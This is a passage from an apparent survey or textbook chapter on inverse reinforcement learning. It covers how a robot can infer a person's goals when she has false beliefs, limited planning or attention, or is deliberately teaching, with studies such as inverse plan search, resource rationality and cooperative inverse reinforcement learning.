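where the first sum runs over the next states s′ and the second over the actions. The person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). Ordinary IRL sets T to the true transition probabilities and looks for the reward function R that best explains the behaviour. Reddy and colleagues reverse this during training. They give the person tasks with known rewards, such as "touch this cup", and look for the T that best explains what she does. The program adjusts T and the Q-values together to make her recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty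 whenever the Q-values fail to satisfy the equation.

Many versions of T can explain the same actions. If she has only tried to reach one cup, the program could infer that she believes every movement of the stick leads straight to it. To narrow the possibilities, Reddy and colleagues use several tasks, which must all fit the same T. They can also require that any result she expects from an action be one that some available action could really produce, so that her error amounts to confusing one control with another.

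Once the program has learned T, it can assist her even if her objective is unknown. It computes the next state she expects from her control input, then takes the real action that comes closest to producing that state. In the joystick example, it turns a full push into a half push.

Twelve people tried this in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags by firing a main engine and two side thrusters. The tasks with known rewards were landings at nine different sites. Without help, players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With its help, they made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

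The assistance clearly helped, but the study gives weaker evidence about what the players believed. A player with slow reactions would also act as if the game ran slowly. The assistance lowered the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier for anyone, and the study compared it only with unassisted play. Some unassisted play also had to come first, to train the program, so practice may have contributed. Reddy and colleagues mention that people might know the true physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. In that case, the problem would be limited planning.

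They tested reward inference only with simulated people in a grid world. When the simulated person had a badly wrong idea of the controls, standard maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn the reward. With the internal T learned beforehand, the same algorithm inferred the reward accurately. A method that learned the reward and the internal T together did better than chance but much worse than learning T first. So the success depended on a training period in which the experimenters already knew what the person wanted. A household robot could create such a period by asking the person to do a few specified tasks.

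Neuroscientists use the same idea to study animals. In inverse rational control, the researcher assumes that an animal acts rationally in a POMDP whose rules it may misunderstand, and looks for the assumed rules and rewards that make its behaviour most likely. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies this to a simulated forager. An animal that returns to an empty feeding site too soon, for example, may overestimate how quickly food reappears there. With the fitted model, the researcher can also estimate what the animal believed at each moment, then look for brain activity that changes with those beliefs. The beliefs are the main result for neuroscientists, whereas a robot needs them mostly to infer the objective correctly.

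### People who are still learning what they like

Reddy and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs about the machine stay the same, which suits someone who has practised for a while. Other people are still learning, and some are still finding out what they like. A person who has just bought a box of unfamiliar teas will try several that she turns out to dislike. A robot that treats these early choices as her preferences will keep buying those teas.

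*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer in this situation. The learner sees the reward after each choice, while the observer sees only the choices. The paper's weaker assumption is that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks to zero over time. Her regret is the total reward she would have received by always choosing the best option minus the total she did receive. This assumption allows almost any method of learning, as long as it eventually works.

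Under this assumption, the observer can keep up with the learner's best option by predicting that she likes best whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from acting on these predictions is at most 1 more than the learner's own regret. The predictions repeat her choices, including her mistakes, one step late, and the extra 1 covers the first guess. In a task with several states, the observer remembers her last choice in each state, and the extra loss is at most the number of states.

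The observer can't count on learning anything more because, as Ng and Russell found, even flawless choices fit more than one reward function. Someone who drinks Earl Grey every day has no regret whether the other teas are worth nothing to her or as much as Earl Grey. Whatever the observer guesses, it will be wrong by a fixed amount every day under at least one of these reward functions, so its total error grows in proportion to time.

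To recover the full preferences, Abdel Sadek and colleagues need stronger assumptions:

- At each step, the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimates of the rewards and a fixed β that the observer knows.
- Her estimates approach the true rewards fast enough that her total error over T steps grows more slowly than T.
- The rewards add up to a known number, which removes the constant that choices can never reveal.
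- She has tried every option at least once, and the guarantee counts errors only from then on.

The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies under the Boltzmann formula. For two teas, the estimated difference in reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the counts, divided by β. Suppose that β = 1 and Earl Grey's true reward to her is 2 higher than green tea's. For the first 20 mornings she doesn't know this and picks at random, and afterwards she picks Earl Grey 88% of the time. If she picks each tea as often as expected, the observer estimates the difference as 1.4 after 100 mornings and 1.9 after 1,000. The estimate improves because the random choices become a smaller share of the total.

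Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the learner's total error grows like the square root of T, then with high probability the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, like the square root of T log T. The average error per step therefore shrinks towards zero. The bound also involves dividing by the probability of the least chosen option, so it can stay very loose for a long time if there is a tea she almost never drinks. This makes sense because the observer has little evidence about how much she dislikes that tea.

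For tasks with several states, the observer estimates the long-run values of actions, and the proof gives less weight to states the learner seldom visits. The proof also assumes that the values of the actions in each state add up to a known number. This is a stronger assumption than it was for a single choice among teas, because the known totals show how good one state is compared with another, which the learner's behaviour does not.

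Other guarantees for the Boltzmann learner remain conjectures, including one on how closely the observer can predict the learner's eventual choice probabilities. The results are mathematical and do not show whether people learn quickly enough to satisfy the assumptions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that their Boltzmann learner does not capture human limitations well, since she must eventually estimate every reward perfectly yet still choose noisily. Someone who has one badly brewed cup of green tea and never tries it again breaks the assumption that estimates improve. A robot that relied on the guarantee would treat her bad first impression as a lasting dislike.

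## Limited planning and attention

Even a well-informed person may open the wrong door, because thinking takes effort. Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants coffee. She put it away last week, but would have to stop and think to remember where. Until she does, both cupboards seem equally likely to hold it. As before, opening a door takes 1 unit of effort and walking between the cupboards takes 3. Trying the near cupboard first then takes 3 units on average. Remembering first and going straight to the right one takes 2.5, plus the effort of remembering. If remembering takes more than half a unit, she is better off opening the near door without trying to remember. A robot whose human model leaves out the effort of thinking has to explain her choice as a slip, a false belief or a wish for tea.

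### Bounded rationality, bounded optimality and resource rationality

Researchers use three similar terms to describe people with limited powers of thought. Herbert Simon introduced one of them, bounded rationality, in the 1950s. He argued that people lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they often satisfice, or settle for one that is good enough. The term applies to anyone with such limits, however well she copes with them.

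In the 1990s, the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed a standard called bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. The standard applies to the program as a whole, so a boundedly optimal chess program may still play a bad move if the extra checking needed to avoid it would cause more losses than it prevented.

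Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar standard to people with resource rationality, the view that people make the best use of their limited time, memory and computation. Ho and Griffiths describe it as maximising expected utility while taking into account the computation required and the limits of cognition. They hope it will explain many known shortcuts and biases with one principle, which engineers could then apply to new situations.

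If the woman always opens the near cupboard first, she is boundedly rational in Simon's sense no matter how easily she could have remembered where the coffee was, but she is resource-rational only if remembering would have taken more than half a unit of effort.

### Choosing what to think about

If thinking takes time or effort, deciding what to think about is itself a decision problem, which researchers describe as a meta-level MDP. Its states are the person's possible beliefs about her options, and its actions are to think, to glance at something, or to stop. Each thought or glance reduces her total reward and may change her beliefs. When she stops, she takes the option that looks best and receives its expected value.

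Suppose a person is choosing a snack. She knows that the chocolate is worth 5 to her, that the crisps are equally likely to be worth 3 or 7, and that the raisins are equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. If she chooses now, she takes the chocolate and gets 5. If she first looks at the crisps, she gets 7 half the time and falls back on the chocolate otherwise, for an average of 6. Looking at the crisps is therefore worth up to 1 unit of effort. Looking at the raisins is worth nothing, because they can't beat the chocolate. If she takes the chocolate without looking at the crisps, a robot can't conclude that she prefers it to the crisps, since she may just have found looking too much trouble.

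In 2021, Frederick Callaway, Antonio Rangel and Thomas Griffiths tested such a model on data from experiments in which people chose between two or three snacks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the model, each moment of looking at a snack gives a noisy sample of its value, and both looking and switching between snacks carry a penalty. The best policy is to look at snacks whose estimated values are high but still uncertain. When there are three snacks, this means soon ignoring one that seems poor, because only the leading two matter for the choice. Looking at either snack is informative when there are only two, since the choice depends on the difference between their values. The policy accounted reasonably well for where people looked and what they chose, including this difference between two-snack and three-snack trials.

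A meta-level MDP is usually harder to solve than the original problem, because its states are all the beliefs a person might have. Most researchers who want to infer goals therefore assume a particular method of planning, without requiring it to be the best possible one, and infer where it stopped or what it left out.

### A planner that gives up and replans

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. Each time she plans, she draws a random search budget, the number of states she examines before she stops. Medium budgets are the most likely. With the settings in the main experiments, the average budget is about 38 states.

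Within this budget she uses a noisy version of A*, a standard search algorithm. For each state s that she could examine next, A* computes

f(s) = c(s) + h(s),

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s and h(s) is a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest f. Here the person picks one by the Boltzmann formula, with −f(s) as its value, so the noise is in her planning and not in her actions. When the budget runs out, she carries out the partial plan that leads to the state she examined last. She replans when she reaches the end of the plan or something unexpected happens.

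Some earlier models of short-sighted people ignored all rewards beyond a fixed number of steps. If the only reward comes at the end, a person modeled this way has no reason to choose one direction over another until that reward is within range. The estimate h(s) gives her a direction even when the goal is far off.

To infer the goal, the observer would have to sum over every plan she might have formed, which is impossible in practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate the sum with an algorithm they call Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps a collection of particles, each of which is a guess about her goal together with a guess about her plan so far:

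1. At the start, the algorithm draws a goal for each particle from the prior.
2. When the person acts, each particle predicts the next state from its plan. If the plan doesn't reach that far, the algorithm extends it by running the limited planner.
3. The algorithm multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the observed state given the predicted one.
4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it replaces the unlikely particles with copies of the likely ones. It can also try out new goals close to where the person is now, or replan from the moment when a particle's plan and her behaviour diverged.

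The share of the total weight on particles with a given goal approximates that goal's posterior probability. Most plans already cover the next step, so each new observation requires little planning.

### Inferring a goal from a failed attempt

One of the test tasks is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and keys that each open one door. In one example, the agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first of the doors between it and the blue gem. Because it didn't collect two other keys first, it can never reach the blue gem.

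Under a Boltzmann model based on perfect planning, the failure is evidence against the blue gem, because someone who wanted that gem and could foresee the dead end would be very unlikely to open the door. The same action is quite likely under the limited planner. Its h(s) counts only the distance to the gem and ignores doors, and a short search may end before it reveals that a key is missing. The algorithm therefore discarded the red gem when the agent passed its door and settled on the blue one when the agent unlocked the wrong door. Children of 18 months seem to make similar inferences, since they offer help to adults whose attempts have failed.

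The two models also give different results when an agent backtracks. In another example, the agent starts towards the blue gem with one key, finds that it needs a second and goes back for it. Bayesian IRL continued to favour the yellow gem after the agent had turned round, because it treats actions as noisy and so gives a fair probability to an agent undoing her own steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues collected judgements from eight people on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. Their algorithm's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with these judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

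They also compared accuracy and speed on four tasks. The Bayesian IRL program computes a Boltzmann policy for every goal before it processes any behaviour. Some of the tasks have too many states for this, so they added an informed version that was given the states the agent would visit. The table shows the share of problems in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

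| Task | Possible goals | Inverse plan search | Bayesian IRL | Informed Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in the gem and server tasks, because it ran out of time before its policies were usable. This result reflects its slow computation more than its human model. The informed version was more accurate than inverse plan search in every task at this stage, though no real observer could use it. Halfway through the path, inverse plan search was more accurate in three of the four tasks. The non-optimal paths, which made up half of the comparison, also favoured inverse plan search,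 because the researchers generated them with the same planner that the algorithm assumes.

Behaviour from real people is a better test. On 30 paths from each of five people, inverse plan search ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem task and 73% in the block task. In simulations where the algorithm assumed the wrong h(s), accuracy rose from 73% to 90% in the gem task, where the agents used a better estimate than the algorithm assumed, but fell from 87% to 43% in the block task, where they used a cruder one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the erratic behaviour that the cruder estimate produces.

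The algorithm also needs a short list of possible goals, which a household robot seldom has. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this requirement by having the program propose goals as it watches. When someone puts the block "i" on the block "n", for example, the program proposes "pink" as the word she is spelling, then tests the proposal by inverse planning. Its simulated person still has a limited search budget, but she uses the search to estimate the value of each action, then picks an action by the Boltzmann formula.

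### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two sources of error besides limited planning to the same planner. At each step, the person may confuse her goal with a similar one, as when someone who means to spell "pear" stacks lettered blocks to spell "paer". She may also do something other than what she planned, such as dropping a block. How long an error lasts helps to distinguish these kinds of error. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys may have made a slip, but if she reaches the bus stop before turning back, she probably forgot to plan for them.

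Alanqary and colleagues showed people animations of agents that made such mistakes, and asked them at intervals which goal was most likely. After "paer", people judged "pear" the most likely goal, and the full model also gave it the highest probability. The Boltzmann model gave "reap" a higher probability, because "paer" is fewer moves from "reap" than from "pear". Across all 16 animations in each task, the full model correlated with the average judgement at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than any of the simpler models.

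The advantage depended on the kind of mistake. For slips in the gem task, models that allow only for slips matched people's judgements slightly better than the full model did. In the block task, the Boltzmann model did well even on planning mistakes, probably because the agents undid them within one or two moves. An engineer who expects only brief errors may therefore gain little from the full model. The researchers fitted each model's settings to the same judgements they used to score it, but the full model did well under most of the settings they tried.

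People could infer the goal without diagnosing the error. When asked afterwards, 81% of participants in the gem task and 70% in the block task noticed that something had gone wrong, but they correctly identified slips as slips only 20% of the time.

Human observers also have limits. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, asked 47 people to guess which item an agent was collecting parts for. People tended to favour items that the agent could finish by an easily predicted route. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.92 with a model that included this bias, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning. Full inverse planning matched people less well the more parts the agent still had to collect. Nakahashi and Yamada chose situations in which the two models disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary situations.

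### Inferring how long someone thought

In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the search budget is random and the observer mainly infers the goal. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) also infers the budget and lets it differ between people. In its opening example, someone prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to it when both are easy to find. When the orange star is just as close but the route is harder to work out, she goes to the blue one. A Boltzmann model based on true values predicts the same choice both times. A model with a limited search explains the change and suggests that a hint at the start would help her.

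The method works for any algorithm that can stop at any point and still give an answer, which computer scientists call an anytime algorithm. Let k be the number of steps after which the person stops thinking. The probability of her action is

P(a | s) = Σ p(k) πₖ(a | s, R),

where the sum runs over the possible values of k, πₖ is the policy she gets by stopping after k steps, and p(k) is how often she stops there. The program looks for the rewards and the distribution p(k) that make the recorded actions most probable. This takes little extra computation, because a run of 20 steps passes through the answers for 1 to 19 on the way.

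Jacob and colleagues tried this in three tasks:

- **Mazes.** Simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead and headed for one of five exits with different rewards. The method predicted 44% of their next moves in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the search depths almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's β was about the same for all five agents.
- **Language.** In records of 948 games, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A thoughtful speaker may call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple, and k is the number of rounds of such reasoning about the other player. The method identified the colour from the description 84.0% of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version and 83.3% for a model with no such reasoning. When they grouped the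 games by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version.
- **Chess.** Here k is the number of positions that a player examines in a standard search. The method predicted 44.2% of human moves when the researchers grouped players by rating. A rival model, which varied how far players trusted their first impressions instead of how long they searched, predicted 43.8%. Without any search, the figure was 42.1%.

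The only large gain comes from the mazes, where the agents' behavior exactly matched the method's assumptions. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors in the mazes to the inferred rewards of the exits, which would be the most useful information for a robot. In the chess experiment, the objective was already known because everyone wanted to win.

With real people, the inferred budgets are more informative than the predictions. The budgets were larger for stronger chess players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while the stronger ones sometimes considered how the listener would interpret the description. A robot could use such estimates to decide how much help someone needs, even if they barely improve its guess about that person's next move.

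### Leaving things out of the plan

People can also save effort by planning with a simplified picture of the situation. Mark Ho and colleagues developed this idea in 2022 under the name "value-guided construal". A construal is the set of objects a person considers. A driver who wants to overtake should consider the car ahead and the one in the passing lane, but can ignore a car parked at the roadside because it doesn't affect the best plan.

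Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, turn this into a method for inferring what someone tends to overlook. The person adopts the construal C with a probability proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢ nᵢ(C)).

V(C) is the average reward she would actually get if she planned as though only the objects in C existed. |C| is the number of objects in C, so each one uses 1 unit of her attention. nᵢ(C) is the number of objects of type i, such as ice patches, and λᵢ is her bias towards noticing them. Without the biases, the formula describes a noisy version of resource rationality. The biases allow for habits, such as those of a driver from southern California who has never had to look out for ice.

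Suppose that ignoring an ice patch would lower a driver's reward by 3 on average. Considering it carries a penalty of 1, so the net benefit is 2, and an unbiased driver considers the ice 88% of the time. With a bias of −10, she considers it about 3 times in 10,000. Now suppose that ignoring a parked car in her path would lower her reward by 100. Even with a bias of −50, the benefit of considering the car far outweighs the bias, so she drives as an unbiased driver would.

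To infer the biases, the program goes through every construal the person might have had. For each one, it multiplies the construal's probability by the probability of the observed actions under the resulting plan. It then adds up these products and searches for the biases that maximize the total. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers in a grid with parked cars, traffic cones and ice. From 125 trips per driver, they recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less accurately, for the reason given in the example. The method is therefore least accurate for biases about objects that are dangerous to ignore.

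They then asked whether ordinary IRL could explain the same behaviour with a different reward function. They fitted IRL to 100 trips by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice, adjusting a bonus for driving on ice, the amount of random choice and the discount factor. The best-fitting driver was much more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly drove over the first of two ice patches, whereas the original driver had visited both about equally often. The researchers chose this scenario to show that such failures can occur. A more flexible reward function might have fitted better, but it would still have explained the behaviour by assuming that the driver likes ice.

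The largest experiment used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers who each took only one other vehicle into account, by hiding all the others from a trained driving program. With 80 trips per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, the method recovered the biases reliably.

All the drivers whose biases were inferred were simulated and followed the model exactly. The program was also given the reward function. The experiments therefore show that an observer can infer a driver's attention when her objective is known, but they don't test whether it can infer her attention and objective together. Each driver also chose a construal at the start of a trip and kept it, whereas a real driver would start paying attention to a child who ran into the road.

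### Routines and measured limits

People also save effort by combining ready-made routines. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone who takes a taxi across a city because she is used to choosing between taxis and walking, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. An observer who assumes she considered every option may conclude that she enjoys sitting in taxis.

Cundy and Filan model a person who chooses by the Boltzmann formula among single actions and longer routines, such as "drive to work". The observer sees only the actions, so the likelihood sums over all the ways of dividing them into routines. In a small taxi task, a simulated driver reached some destinations by way of familiar places, and the observer had to infer which squares were free to drive through. Bayesian IRL without routines gave the true reward a lower probability as the number of observed trips grew. Given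 five trips and only rough information about the driver's possible routines, their method gave the true reward a probability of 55%, compared with less than 3% for Bayesian IRL.

They also tested it on real players of Wikispeedia, a game in which people click through Wikipedia links to reach a target page. The program had to tell the player's target from a random page equally far away. Adding routines for reaching popular pages such as "United States" raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%. The method is practical only for small problems so far, because the number of ways to divide a sequence into routines can grow exponentially.

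Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, show how to infer the ways a person's decisions depart from a known goal, whereas the usual aim is to infer the goal. An investigator studying a doctor's decisions, for example, may already know what the doctor should be trying to achieve. The framework lets the investigator fix some parts of the human model, such as the reward function, and infer the rest. In the main example, the inferred parts are how flexibly the doctor departs from standard practice, how optimistic her beliefs are, and how readily she revises them after a surprise. Each corresponds to the cost of processing some kind of information, as in the information-cost derivation of the Boltzmann formula.

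### Can any behaviour count as resource-rational?

Critics of resource rationality object that a researcher can decide how much effort thinking takes after seeing the behaviour. If the woman opens the near cupboard at once, the researcher can conclude that recalling where the coffee is takes her more than half a unit of effort, and if she stops to think, that it takes less. She counts as resource-rational either way, so calling her that doesn't explain what she did. A robot with the same freedom could fit many different objectives to her walk by changing its assumptions about what she finds hard to think about.

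One reply is that the effort of thinking has to stay the same across situations. Suppose the near cupboard sticks and takes 4 units to open. Guessing then takes 6 units on average, and recalling first takes 4 plus the effort of recalling, so recalling first is better if that effort is below 2. Someone for whom recalling takes 1 unit should guess when the door opens easily and recall first when it sticks. If she recalled first when the door opened easily and guessed when it stuck, no fixed effort could explain her choices, and they would count against the theory.

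Researchers can also look for evidence of the costs beyond people's choices. In the snack study, the costs had to account for where people looked as well as what they chose. In Jacob and colleagues' chess data, the inferred budgets rose when players had more time, as expected if the budgets measure thinking. Lieder and Griffiths defend resource rationality as a method for building models, in which the researcher assumes some costs, derives the best strategy, compares it with what people do and revises the assumptions. This answers the objection only if the revised model predicts behaviour that the researcher did not use to revise it. Each extra adjustable setting also weakens the test. Banerjee and colleagues' formula makes definite predictions when the cost is fixed at 1 unit per object, but once the biases can vary, it also fits drivers who allocate their attention badly.

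Jarrett and colleagues avoid the objection by describing their inferred parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not a scientific account of what happens in a doctor's head. They also accept that an investigator can learn nothing useful from behaviour without assuming something about how it came about, so they fix the reward function before inferring the doctor's limits. A household robot that wants to learn someone's objective must instead fix that person's limits first, perhaps by measuring them in tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did for people's beliefs about how a machine's controls work.

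## People who know the robot is watching

Most of the human models so far describe a person who acts as if nobody were learning from her. But the woman in the kitchen may know that the robot is watching. Even if she wants coffee, she may open the near cupboard just to show the robot the tea, though she has no reason to do that if she thinks it has already seen the tea. So to interpret her action, the robot has to estimate what she believes about its beliefs.

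To interpret the actions of a person who knows it is watching, a robot needs second-order theory of mind. With first-order theory of mind, the robot models the person's beliefs and desires about the world, such as her belief that the coffee is in the far cupboard. With second-order theory of mind, it also models her beliefs about someone else's beliefs, such as her belief that the robot expects to find the coffee in the near cupboard. Researchers call this reasoning recursive because more levels can always be added.

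### Showing and doing

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people act differently when they mean to teach. Sixty people moved a figure across a small grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be either safe or dangerous, which made eight possible reward functions. Stepping on a dangerous tile lost 2 points. In each round, the researchers told participants which colours were dangerous. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group earned points the same way and also knew that another person would watch their path, work out from it which colours were safe, and then cross a different grid. Any points this learner won went to the teacher as a bonus.

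People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while people who were showing it walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between two safe colours. On average, people showing the task returned to a previously visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those only doing it. Both groups won about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles lost no points. In a kitchen, such detours would take time, so people might teach less.

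Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL program, which assumes the person is simply doing the task, not teaching. Its estimates were still closer to the true rewards when it learned from people who were showing.

### One round of teaching and learning

Ho and colleagues model the teacher as someone who reasons about a learner, who in turn reasons about a person doing the task. For a demonstration d and a reward function R,

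P_learner(R | d) is proportional to P_doing(d | R) × P(R), and

P_teacher(d | R) is proportional to P_learner(R | d)^α.

The first line is ordinary Bayesian IRL. In the second, the teacher favours demonstrations that would lead this learner to the true reward. The exponent α sets how strongly she favours them. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she approaches always choosing the most informative demonstration. A learner who knows she is teaching can replace P_doing with P_teacher in the first line, a teacher can anticipate that learner, and so on.

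Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. Suppose a person can cross a garden on the grass or on an equally long pavement. If the grass is allowed, someone who is simply walking takes each route half the time. If it isn't, she always takes the pavement. The robot starts by considering it equally likely that the grass is allowed or forbidden, and α = 1.

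1. The robot assumes that she is simply walking. If she takes the grass, it is certain that the grass is allowed. If she takes the pavement, it gives this a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 33%.
2. A teacher who wants to convey that the grass is allowed compares these results, 1 for the grass and 1/3 for the pavement. She takes the grass with a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%.
3. A robot that expects her to teach learns more from seeing her on the pavement. It gives the grass being allowed a probability of only 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20%.

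After another round, the teacher takes the grass 83% of the time when it is allowed, and seeing her on the pavement lowers the robot's probability that it is allowed to 14%. If α is very large, seeing her on the pavement proves after a single round that the grass is forbidden.

These equations leave out the teacher's own interest in the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, add it by giving the teacher a combined reward at each step,

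R(s, a, s′) + κ(b′ − b),

where b and b′ are the probabilities that the learner gives to the true reward function before and after the step, and κ is how much she cares about teaching. With κ = 10, an action that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8 is worth an extra 3 points, so she will accept a detour that loses her 2.

Ho and colleagues then showed all 464 recorded paths from the earlier experiment to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the person who made the path had been trying to teach. Telling observers that the person was trying to show them something multiplied the odds by only 1.14. This effect did not differ significantly depending on whether the observers had been told the truth, so the instruction may simply have made them watch more carefully.

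### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In these experiments, the learner only watches, but a household robot also acts, and the person benefits when it acts well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game, called CIRL, between a person and a robot. The two act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the robot learns what the person wants, so the person has a reason to make it clear.

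Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person in this game does not do best by acting as if she were alone. Suppose walking on the grass is allowed, but the grass is wet, so crossing it takes 1 unit more effort than taking the pavement. On her own, she would take the pavement. But suppose a robot is watching, and it will keep off the grass if it sees her take the pavement. It is about to run ten errands, each worth 2 units more to her if it cuts across the grass. By crossing the grass once herself, she gives up 1 unit and gains 20.

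Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solve the game by turning it into a POMDP in which each action is a rule that specifies what the person would do under every possible objective. With 5 physical actions and 10 objectives, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or almost 10 million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also lets the designer use a human model other than perfect rationality. In the paper's solutions to larger problems, the person taught, and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

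A solution to the game may be useless with real people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that, in an efficient strategy, the human might transmit the parameters of the reward function to the robot, after which both players could plan as usual. In the kitchen, three taps on a cupboard might mean that coffee is worth 3. This works only if the woman and the robot have agreed on a code and she can state her objective in numbers. If she could state it that way, the robot would not need to infer it from her behaviour.

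Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the arbitrary code with a model of how people teach. The person still chooses her actions by the Boltzmann formula, but the value of an action now depends on the robot's current beliefs as well as her objective, because it includes the help she can expect once the robot has learned from the action. The robot uses this model of her to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. She is "pedagogic" because she chooses actions partly for what they convey, and the robot is "pragmatic" because it takes this into account. Each strategy depends on the other, so a solution is a pair of mutually consistent strategies. There may be more than one such pair, and the person and the robot could then follow different ones. Solutions are also hard to compute for large problems.

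### Which wrong guess costs more?

A robot may not know whether someone is teaching it. Milli and Dragan call a person "literal" if she simply does the task and "pedagogic" if she teaches a robot that assumes she is literal. They label the robot by which kind of person it assumes she is. The table shows the error for each of the four pairs in the grass example. The error is the average squared difference between the robot's probability that the grass is allowed and the truth (1 if it is allowed, 0 if not), when both possibilities are equally likely.

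| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0.100 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.111 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.167 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.180 |

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal one, because she has adapted her behaviour to that robot. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because it is the best response to her. They also show that, with a pedagogic person, a pedagogic robot does at least as well as a literal one, because its strategy is the best response to her.

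Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption is safer. But the two mismatched pairs contain different people, and a pedagogic person is easier to learn from, whatever the robot assumes. A designer can't choose the person, so they need to know how much the wrong model increases the error with each kind. In the example, the increases are almost the same, at 0.013 with a literal person and 0.011 with a pedagogic one. The theorem does guarantee that the literal robot's worst result with these two people is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's.

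The evidence from real people is more favourable to the literal robot. Milli and Dragan had each robot use the recorded paths from the coloured-tile experiment to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were showing, though not significantly. When simulated teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot was more accurate, as the theorem predicts.

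One reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so as the model assumes. The pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in these simulations, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

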